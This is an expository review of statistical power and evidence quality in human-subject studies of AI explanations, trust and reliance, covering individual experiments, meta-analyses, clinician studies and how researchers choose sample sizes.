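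Warmth made no visible difference to switching. Among people who first approved the budget, 57% switched in both the warm-assistant and neutral-assistant groups. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 11 percentage points in each direction, so warmth could still have an effect large enough to matter to a company that advises thousands of people.

The style of the assistant did affect confidence in the experts. Warmth or personalisation alone made the assistant less persuasive than the neutral version, while the two together restored most of the loss. This interaction was significant (p = 0.017), but its size may be exaggerated. The researchers calculated that their experiment had 80% power only for a standardised interaction of 0.24 or more, and they found one of 0.20. If the true interaction were half the size of the estimate, about one in four such experiments would detect it.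 Neither warmth nor personalisation had a significant effect when averaged over both levels of the other, so the claim that each alone reduces persuasion depends on the interaction replicating in a new sample.

### An adviser's mistakes and the AI that caught them

Not every experiment with small groups finds small or doubtful effects. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people to play students who were choosing courses with the help of a human adviser. The adviser worked without AI, asked an AI to check the choices, or had an AI that checked them automatically. Each of these three versions was run both with and without the adviser at first overlooking an invalid choice, which made six groups of 22 to 29 people. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule, and the AI never made a mistake.

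The adviser's mistakes lowered every rating of the adviser. The reported tests imply effects of 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. About 78 people saw a mistake and about 78 did not, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

The AI's role had no significant effect on any rating, and Kim, Daneshi and colleagues conclude that visible AI correction does not shift trust from the adviser to the AI. But each of the three roles had only about 50 people, so the smallest detectable difference between any two roles is 0.55. An effect of 0.18 would have reached significance about 15% of the time.

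The experiment was even less able to show whether an AI check softens the effect of a mistake. People rated how likely they were to use the same adviser again, from 1 to 7:

| | No mistake | Mistake | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

With automatic checks, trust in the adviser fell less than a third as much after a mistake as it did without AI. The difference between the two falls is 1.36 points, or 2.3 standard errors. This could easily be chance, because it is the largest of three such differences on one of several outcomes, and the overall test of the interaction was not significant. However, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.7 points or more, which would mean that automatic checks prevented about 85% of the fall in trust. To detect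 a reduction by half, it would need about 75 people in each of the four groups compared.

The researchers planned for an interaction of *f* = 0.25, a medium effect by textbook standards. In this design, an interaction of that size means the effect of a mistake differs between AI roles by at least one standard deviation. On most ratings, that difference is larger than the average effect of a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out smaller interactions.

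They also report Bayesian analyses, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. For ratings in the groups with AI, the results favoured leaving out the AI's role by factors of about 4 to 7, and leaving out the interaction by factors of about 4 to 15. These factors depend on the range of effects included in the model with an effect. The default settings include large effects, so the model without an effect can fit the data better even if the true effect is 0.2.

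The difference between the results for mistakes and for AI roles is therefore partly due to the sample size of 157 people. People clearly care whether their adviser gets things right, but it would take a larger experiment to find out whether, and how much, they also care who catches the error.

### When ratings and behaviour diverge

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a gap between how people perceive an AI and how it influences them. Yazan and colleagues similarly conclude that style changed people's confidence in the experts but not their decisions. A warning that lowers trust without changing behaviour might give users and regulators a false sense of protection. But researchers need to compare the effects on perception and behaviour directly to establish that such a gap exists.

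Both effects come from the same people, so the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2/*n*) × √(2(1 − *r*)),

where *n* is the number of people per group and *r* is the correlation between the two measures, with both scored in the direction of the expected change. For groups of 650 and a correlation of zero, this is 0.078.

The warning about flattery lowered performance trust by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08. These effects are almost the same size, although only one is significant. The drop in moral trust was 0.10 larger than the change in feeling in the right, but that difference is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The best evidence that the effects differ comes from the warning about harms, which lowered moral trust by 0.16 and changed intent to repair by only −0.01. That difference is 2.2 standard errors from zero, but it is also the most striking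 of several possible comparisons.

In the flood experiment, the standardised interaction between warmth and personalisation was 0.20 for confidence in the experts and 0.08 for the final decision. The scales are not exactly comparable, but if the two estimates were independent, they would differ by about 0.9 standard errors, which is too little to show that style affected confidence more than decisions. A yes-or-no decision also records less than a scale from 0 to 100, since someone whose support for the budget falls from strong to lukewarm may still approve it.

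*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that breaks a chatbot's answers about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which ones the papers support. Each of 26 NASA researchers edited two drafts written by a language model, one with this tool and one with ordinary links to the sources. Their average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with the tool and 4.22 with the links (p = 0.015).

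Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged, ignoring minor words, with a score of 1 meaning no edits. The average was 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 with the links (p = 0.31), and they conclude that greater caution did not change behaviour. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.12 if each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and from about −0.12 to 0.16 if the scores are unrelated. A fall in reliance as large as the fall in trust, relative to the spread of scores, would be a difference of about −0.11. Only the first interval excludes this, and narrowly, so 26 people were too few to show whether reliance fell that much.

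The two measures also concern different things, a problem that more participants would not solve. People rated their trust in the model that had answered their questions, but the reliance score came from a draft that the researchers had prepared in advance with the same model. A reader who checks the draft and finds it correct will leave it unchanged, as will a reader who never checks it. Someone who trusts every word may still rewrite the draft to improve its style. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that learning an unfamiliar tool left people less time for editing, and participants did rate the tool as harder to use than the links. If so, people might have become more cautious but lacked the time to act on their caution.

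Noise in the behavioural measure can also produce an apparent gap. Suppose that 60% of the variation in answers to a single question reflects real differences between people and the rest is random. A true effect of 0.15 standard deviations would then shrink to 0.15 × √0.6, or about 0.12, and detecting it would take two thirds more people. Effects shrink less on trust questionnaires with many items. Ibrahim and colleagues measured participants' sense of being in the right with one question, so the comparison with trust was slightly uneven.

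A gap between people's opinions of an AI and their behaviour is convincing when the behavioural measure would have detected a change large enough to matter. The beer-review task that Bansal and colleagues used comes closer to this standard because it measured accuracy precisely. Expert highlights made the AI's help seem more useful but did not significantly improve accuracy.

Even then, we should expect behaviour to change less than trust. Trust and reliance had an overall correlation of about 0.4 in the fact-checking experiment. If a warning lowers trust by 0.18 standard deviations and affects behaviour only through trust, that correlation implies a change in behaviour of at most about 0.07 standard deviations, unless another factor masks a stronger link. The estimates for the flattery warning, 0.08 and 0.06, are about that size. An experiment would need about 3,200 people per group to detect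 such a change reliably, which is more than Ibrahim and colleagues had in all four groups together.

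## What the experiments show when pooled

Few teams can recruit thousands of people per condition, but a meta-analysis can combine experiments that are too small on their own. It converts each result into a standardised difference and averages them, giving more weight to precise estimates. In the simplest version, each experiment's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error. Suppose one experiment on explanations finds *d* = 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2 (50 people per group), and another finds 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 (200 per group). Their weights are 25 and 100, so the pooled estimate is

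(25 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.1) / 125 = 0.16,

with a standard error of 1/√125, or 0.09.

This version assumes that both experiments estimate the same true effect, which is unlikely here because the tasks, systems and participants differ. A random-effects model instead lets the true effect vary between experiments and estimates its average. The I² statistic is the share of the variation between estimates that sampling error does not explain.

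### The gain in accuracy from explanations

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 reports. Participants made decisions such as whether a borrower would repay a loan or whether a meal exceeded a certain fat content, and the outcome was the share they got right. Haag included only between-subjects comparisons, because when participants go through several conditions, practice and carry-over can affect the later ones. This rule excluded 47 reports.

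People who had AI advice with explanations were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people who had no support (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of that gain probably comes from the advice, because people who saw advice with explanations were only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who saw advice alone. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is typical when people make ten decisions, the explanations added about 1.4 points, or one more correct decision in every 75. The table divides this second comparison by type of explanation and by risk of bias.

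| Experiments | Gain over AI advice alone (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Contribution of each input | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and if-then rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Explanations that show the contribution of each input are the only type with a significant gain, but the types do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect accuracy, but the data cannot establish this. The gap between input-contribution and counterfactual explanations is 0.13, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.38, so one type could still be clearly better. The meta-analysis covers only three types of explanation,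 so its results do not directly apply to the written reasoning of language models.

The risk-of-bias ratings come from a standard checklist, which covers points such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Seventeen experiments had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The effects differ significantly between these categories (p = 0.02), which suggests that weak methods inflate the apparent benefit of explanations. However, the pattern depends heavily on the four high-risk experiments. The other two categories differ by only 0.06, and their order is reversed in the comparison with no support (0.62 for low risk and 0.37 for some concerns). Without the high-risk experiments, the average gain over AI advice alone hardly changes, but at 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) it is no longer significant.

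Haag rated experiments as low risk if their only problem was the lack of a public analysis plan, because preregistration is uncommon in much of the field. A test for publication bias found no sign of it (p = 0.52), but such tests often miss moderate bias. Researchers who try several analyses can also inflate results even if they publish every experiment.

The effects also varied around this average. I² was 50%, which implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.2 if the comparisons were similarly precise. Explanations would then raise accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations or more in some settings and lower it in about a third of all settings. When Haag removed the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons, I² fell to 15% and the average was 0.10. Haag infers that a few unusual conditions caused most of the variation. But removing extreme values always makes the rest look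 more alike, and about three of the 68 comparisons would be that extreme even if the effects followed a bell curve.

It would be hard to settle with a single experiment whether the average effect is 0.09 or zero. The experiment would need 1,940 people per group, or 3,880 in total, which is about half the 7,706 people in all of Haag's comparisons with AI advice alone.

### Why accuracy cannot stand in for trust

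Haag notes that accuracy does not measure whether people trust a system to the right degree. It also does not show whether trust rose or fell, because following the advice more often can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how often the AI is right.

Trust and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. In one, explanations improved optometrists' attitudes towards an AI but made their diagnoses worse. In another, on remote screening for strep throat, explanations made clinicians more accurate but less favourable towards the AI.

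A small average effect on accuracy can therefore occur alongside a large effect on trust, a small one or none. Finding out which requires pooling the experiments' measurements of trust.

### A correlation between explainability and trust

In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210.) If every study had compared two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without, a correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a difference in trust of 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times Haag's estimate for accuracy.

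But 30 of the 90 studies used interviews or observation, which do not naturally produce a correlation coefficient. The other 60 used questionnaires. The studies also covered a broad range of subjects, with 17 on data governance and ethics, 22 on algorithmic transparency and reducing bias, and 18 on interface design. Atf and Lewis do not list the studies or separate experiments from surveys, so readers cannot tell how many randomly assigned people to see explanations.

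A survey can produce the same correlation even if explanations have no effect on trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, in which those who found an AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust it. Understanding the results may have made them trust the AI, but physicians who already liked AI may have rated everything about it more highly, including how understandable it was. If a general liking for AI correlated at 0.44 with each of the two ratings, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.44², or about 0.19, between them.

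The narrow interval describes uncertainty about the average correlation, not how much correlations vary between studies. I² was 78%, so most of the variation between studies reflects real differences in their measures or participants. If the interval takes this variation into account and the studies were similarly precise, the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1 and mostly lie between 0 and 0.4. A designer who adds an explanation to a particular system therefore cannot count on getting the average result.

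People who find AI systems more explainable tend to trust them somewhat more, at least in published studies. We can't infer from this result how much trust would change if a company added explanations to a system and changed nothing else. Estimating that would take a meta-analysis of randomised experiments with trust as the outcome.

### Small studies of clinicians

Doctors and nurses are expensive to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small. In a review, Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. They rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

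These findings rest on very different evidence. One of the three studies that found no effect involved two physicians. One of the five increases came from a survey of ten people, and another from a study that did not report how many clinicians took part. The survey in Taiwan also counts as an increase. In another study, about 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had raised their trust. People can misjudge what changed their minds, and asking them whether their trust has risen encourages them to say yes.

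Jackson and colleagues required each study to have at least 30 participants. At the last stage of screening, they excluded 222 studies for having too few, almost five times as many as they kept. The median study in the review had 86 participants. If researchers divide 86 people into two equal groups, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is 0.6 standard deviations.

Ten of the studies examined how explanations affect attitudes related to trust. Four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. The review's abstract nevertheless states that explainable AI increased clinicians' trust. Explanations improved performance in five studies, worsened it in two and had no detected effect in six.

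Two recent studies show how much a verdict can leave out. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 radiologists, oncologists and other professionals examined ultrasound images of breast tissue, first without AI and then with the AI's diagnosis. Later stages added the probability of each possible diagnosis, the location of the suspected tumour and finally the AI's confidence about parts of that location. Everyone went through the stages in this order, so growing familiarity with the system could explain any change, as in the melanoma study.

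Rezaeian and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust for each image. They grouped images by whether the AI's highest probability was below 90% or at least 90%, and compared each group with images from the stage that showed no probabilities. Trust was 0.16 points lower when the displayed confidence was low (p = 0.023) and 0.10 points higher when it was high (p = 0.169). The researchers write in their abstract that high confidence scores substantially increased trust, but this increase was small and not statistically significant.

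The fall in trust is better supported, but the scores may not have caused it. The researchers did not assign the scores at random. An AI tends to be less certain about ambiguous images, and clinicians might doubt its diagnoses of those images even without seeing a score. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing half of the clinicians the scores and the other half the same diagnoses without them.

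Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence scores led to overreliance and made clinicians less accurate, but the published figures look wrong. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low scores (p = 0.675). Both results can be correct only if the estimate for low scores is about 30 times less precise than the estimate for high scores, yet the corresponding estimates for trust are almost equally precise. Swapping the two p-values would remove the discrepancy and would mean that clinicians did worse on images about which the AI was uncertain, with no sign that high scores reduced their accuracy. Swapping the two differences in accuracy would also remove it, but would mean that high scores lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Determining which correction is right would require the original data.

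*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient is likely to deteriorate. Each of the 39 nurses and physicians judged five patient cases and saw all three types for every case, in random order. After each explanation, they rated from −2 to 2 how far they agreed that it had increased their trust in the model's predictions.

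| Type of explanation | Average agreement during the cases | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each input | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| If-then rule | 0.30 | 0.41 |

During the cases, explanations that showed the contribution of each input scored significantly higher than counterfactuals (by 0.17, p = 0.007) and rules (by 0.21, p = 0.001), after adjustment for other factors. In the final questionnaire, the adjusted gap was 0.24 for both comparisons but not significant (p = 0.059). The final ratings are still consistent with the earlier ones. The gap was slightly larger, but the estimate was less precise because each clinician rated each type only once, compared with five times during the cases. The earlier p-values may be somewhat too small, because the statistical model accounted for differences between clinicians in their general level of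 agreement but not in which type they preferred.

This study is fairly good evidence that clinicians favour explanations of the first type. It is much weaker evidence that all three types increase trust, because nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, and Brown and colleagues only asked people whether their trust had risen. The study also cannot show whether trust became more appropriate. In all five cases the model warned of a high risk, and an expert had checked that the patients seemed to be at high risk, so participants had no wrong predictions to reject.

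### Why counting verdicts misleads

Reviews like the two on clinicians sort studies into those that found an increase, a decrease or no effect. These counts can be mixed even when every study estimates the same true effect, so mixed counts alone don't show that explanations work in some settings and not in others.

Suppose that explanations always raise trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and that every study has 40 people per group, close to the median for two equal groups in Jackson and colleagues' review. The standard error is √(2/40) = 0.22, so an increase is significant only if the estimate is above 0.44. Estimates vary around 0.3, and 27% of them would exceed 0.44. Out of ten studies, two or three would report that explanations raise trust, and the rest would report no significant effect. The chance that most of the ten would find a significant increase is about 3%.

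Adding more studies makes the problem worse. Of a hundred such studies, about 27 would find an effect and 73 would not, so a reader who goes by the majority would almost certainly reach the wrong answer. Pooling the estimates avoids this. The average of ten studies has a standard error of 0.22/√10 = 0.07, so the true effect is more than four standard errors from zero and a meta-analysis would detect it 99% of the time.

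Counting also discards the size of each effect and gives a study of two physicians the same weight as a survey of 295. The count also depends on how reviewers read each paper. Both reviews include an experiment in which 223 physicians examined X-rays with AI advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues record it as having no effect on trust, while Jackson and colleagues list it among the four studies in which explanations improved attitudes related to trust. The reviewers may have looked at different ratings, but reclassifying this study as having no effect would change Jackson and colleagues' count to three increases, three decreases and four without an effect.

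The table compares the reviews with what ten studies would find on average if the true effect were always 0.3.

| | Increase | No effect detected | Decrease | Depends on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from ten studies with *d* = 0.3 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 0.005 | – |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 3 | – |

Low power could easily explain the mixture of increases and null results, but not the decreases. If the true effect is 0.3, a study finds a significant decrease only when its estimate falls more than three standard errors below the true value, which happens in about one study in 2,000. Even if explanations had no effect, only one study in 40 would find a significant decrease, and the chance of three or more such findings among ten studies would be about 0.2%.

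That last figure assumes one test per study. If each study measured five unrelated attitudes and the reviewers counted any significant decrease, the chance would be about 11%. Some of the decreases could therefore be false positives, and the reviewers may have counted others that were not statistically significant. But if the decreases are real, the effect of explanations must differ from study to study.

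One likely reason is that explanations can expose bad advice. In two of the three studies with a decrease, trust fell when the AI explained advice that was wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is desirable, because clinicians who distrust wrong advice are less likely to follow it. The moral-judgement experiment described earlier supports the same mechanism, because contradictions and invented details in a model's reasoning clearly lowered people's trust.

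Whether a study finds an increase or a decrease could then depend on how many mistakes the researchers included. Suppose an explanation raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations when the advice is right and lowers it by 0.6 when the advice is wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong advice, the average effect is

0.3 × (1 − *w*) − 0.6 × *w* = 0.3 − 0.9*w*.

If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the study would find an average increase of 0.21. If one in three were wrong, it would find no average change, and if one in two were wrong, it would find an average decrease of 0.15. A review would record three different results, although the explanation had the same useful effect each time.

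But explanations do not always expose the AI's errors. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations were more likely to harm clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong. A meta-analysis pooling the effects of explanations separately for right and wrong advice would be much more informative than a count of the studies' verdicts. It would need studies to report both results, but only 13 of the 45 clinician studies separated right advice from wrong.

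### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most work on explainable AI includes no experiments with people that a meta-analysis could pool. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. A narrower search for signs of human involvement left 253. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, tested an explanation on people.

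The true share is probably higher. The narrower search checked titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not for "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. Peters and Carman searched for that phrase and found 220 papers with user studies by July 2022, well above the 128 in the later and supposedly broader count. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020, of which 22% reported user studies. The two surveys also started from different collections of papers, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the whole field, but both support the conclusion that most papers do not test explanations on people.

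A meta-analyst could learn little about trust from some of the existing tests. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues identified, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether something was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one.

### How researchers choose their sample sizes

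Peters and Carman examined 220 papers and accepted almost any reason for a sample size, including a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies, but 88.2% of the papers gave none. The papers that gave a reason had significantly larger samples (p = 0.009), although this does not show that writing a justification makes researchers recruit more people. Teams with more money or training may both recruit more people and justify their sample sizes.

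They also found that 68.2% of the papers generalised without restriction, for example by writing "users prefer" instead of "participants preferred". A paper counted if its main sections contained at least one such sentence, so the figure partly reflects writing style. Still, 127 of these 150 papers did not justify their sample size, so readers had little basis for judging whether the broad claims were sound.

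Peters and Carman report no evidence that quantitative papers with broader claims had larger samples. Here too, the estimate was fairly consistent even though the main result was not significant. The correlation was 0.17, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.34 (p = 0.061). When they left out preprints that had not been peer reviewed, it was 0.21 and significant (p = 0.027). Researchers with larger samples may be slightly more willing to generalise, but the link is weak at best.

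More recent studies often include a power analysis, which is an improvement, but the sample size it gives depends on the effect size that researchers assume. Many use a "medium" effect from a textbook. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tests a chatbot that helps people interpret explanations, assumed *f* = 0.25 and arrived at 53 people in each of six conditions. In a comparison of three conditions, an effect of that size means that one differs from the other two by about half a standard deviation.

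That may be reasonable for the study's own outcome, how accurately people understood the explanations, because presentation can have large effects on understanding, as the experiments with apartment prices showed. It would be far too optimistic for the accuracy of decisions. If the true gain is 0.09, as Haag estimates, two groups of 53 would have barely more power than the 7% calculated earlier for groups of 50.

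Cau and Spano planned for a smaller effect of *d* = 0.25, which they also call medium, and calculated that they needed 286 people for their six conditions. That sample may be enough for an overall test that uses every decision, but it is too small to show which explanation is better. Detecting a difference of 0.25 between any two conditions, using one average score per person, would require about 250 people in each condition, or 1,500 altogether.

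Researchers sometimes use results from their own data instead of textbook values, but this can produce strange answers. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a set of tools for running such experiments, calculated that detecting differences in accuracy between six conditions would take 154 people for a dataset on German loan applicants and 22,395 for another dataset. The paper attributes the gap to noisier results on the second dataset. But the required sample also depends on the differences between the conditions, and it grows without limit as those differences approach zero. The second figure may be so large only because the six groups scored almost the same on that dataset. And 154 may be far too low if chance exaggerated the differences on the loan task, so a team that recruited that many people would probably detect no difference.
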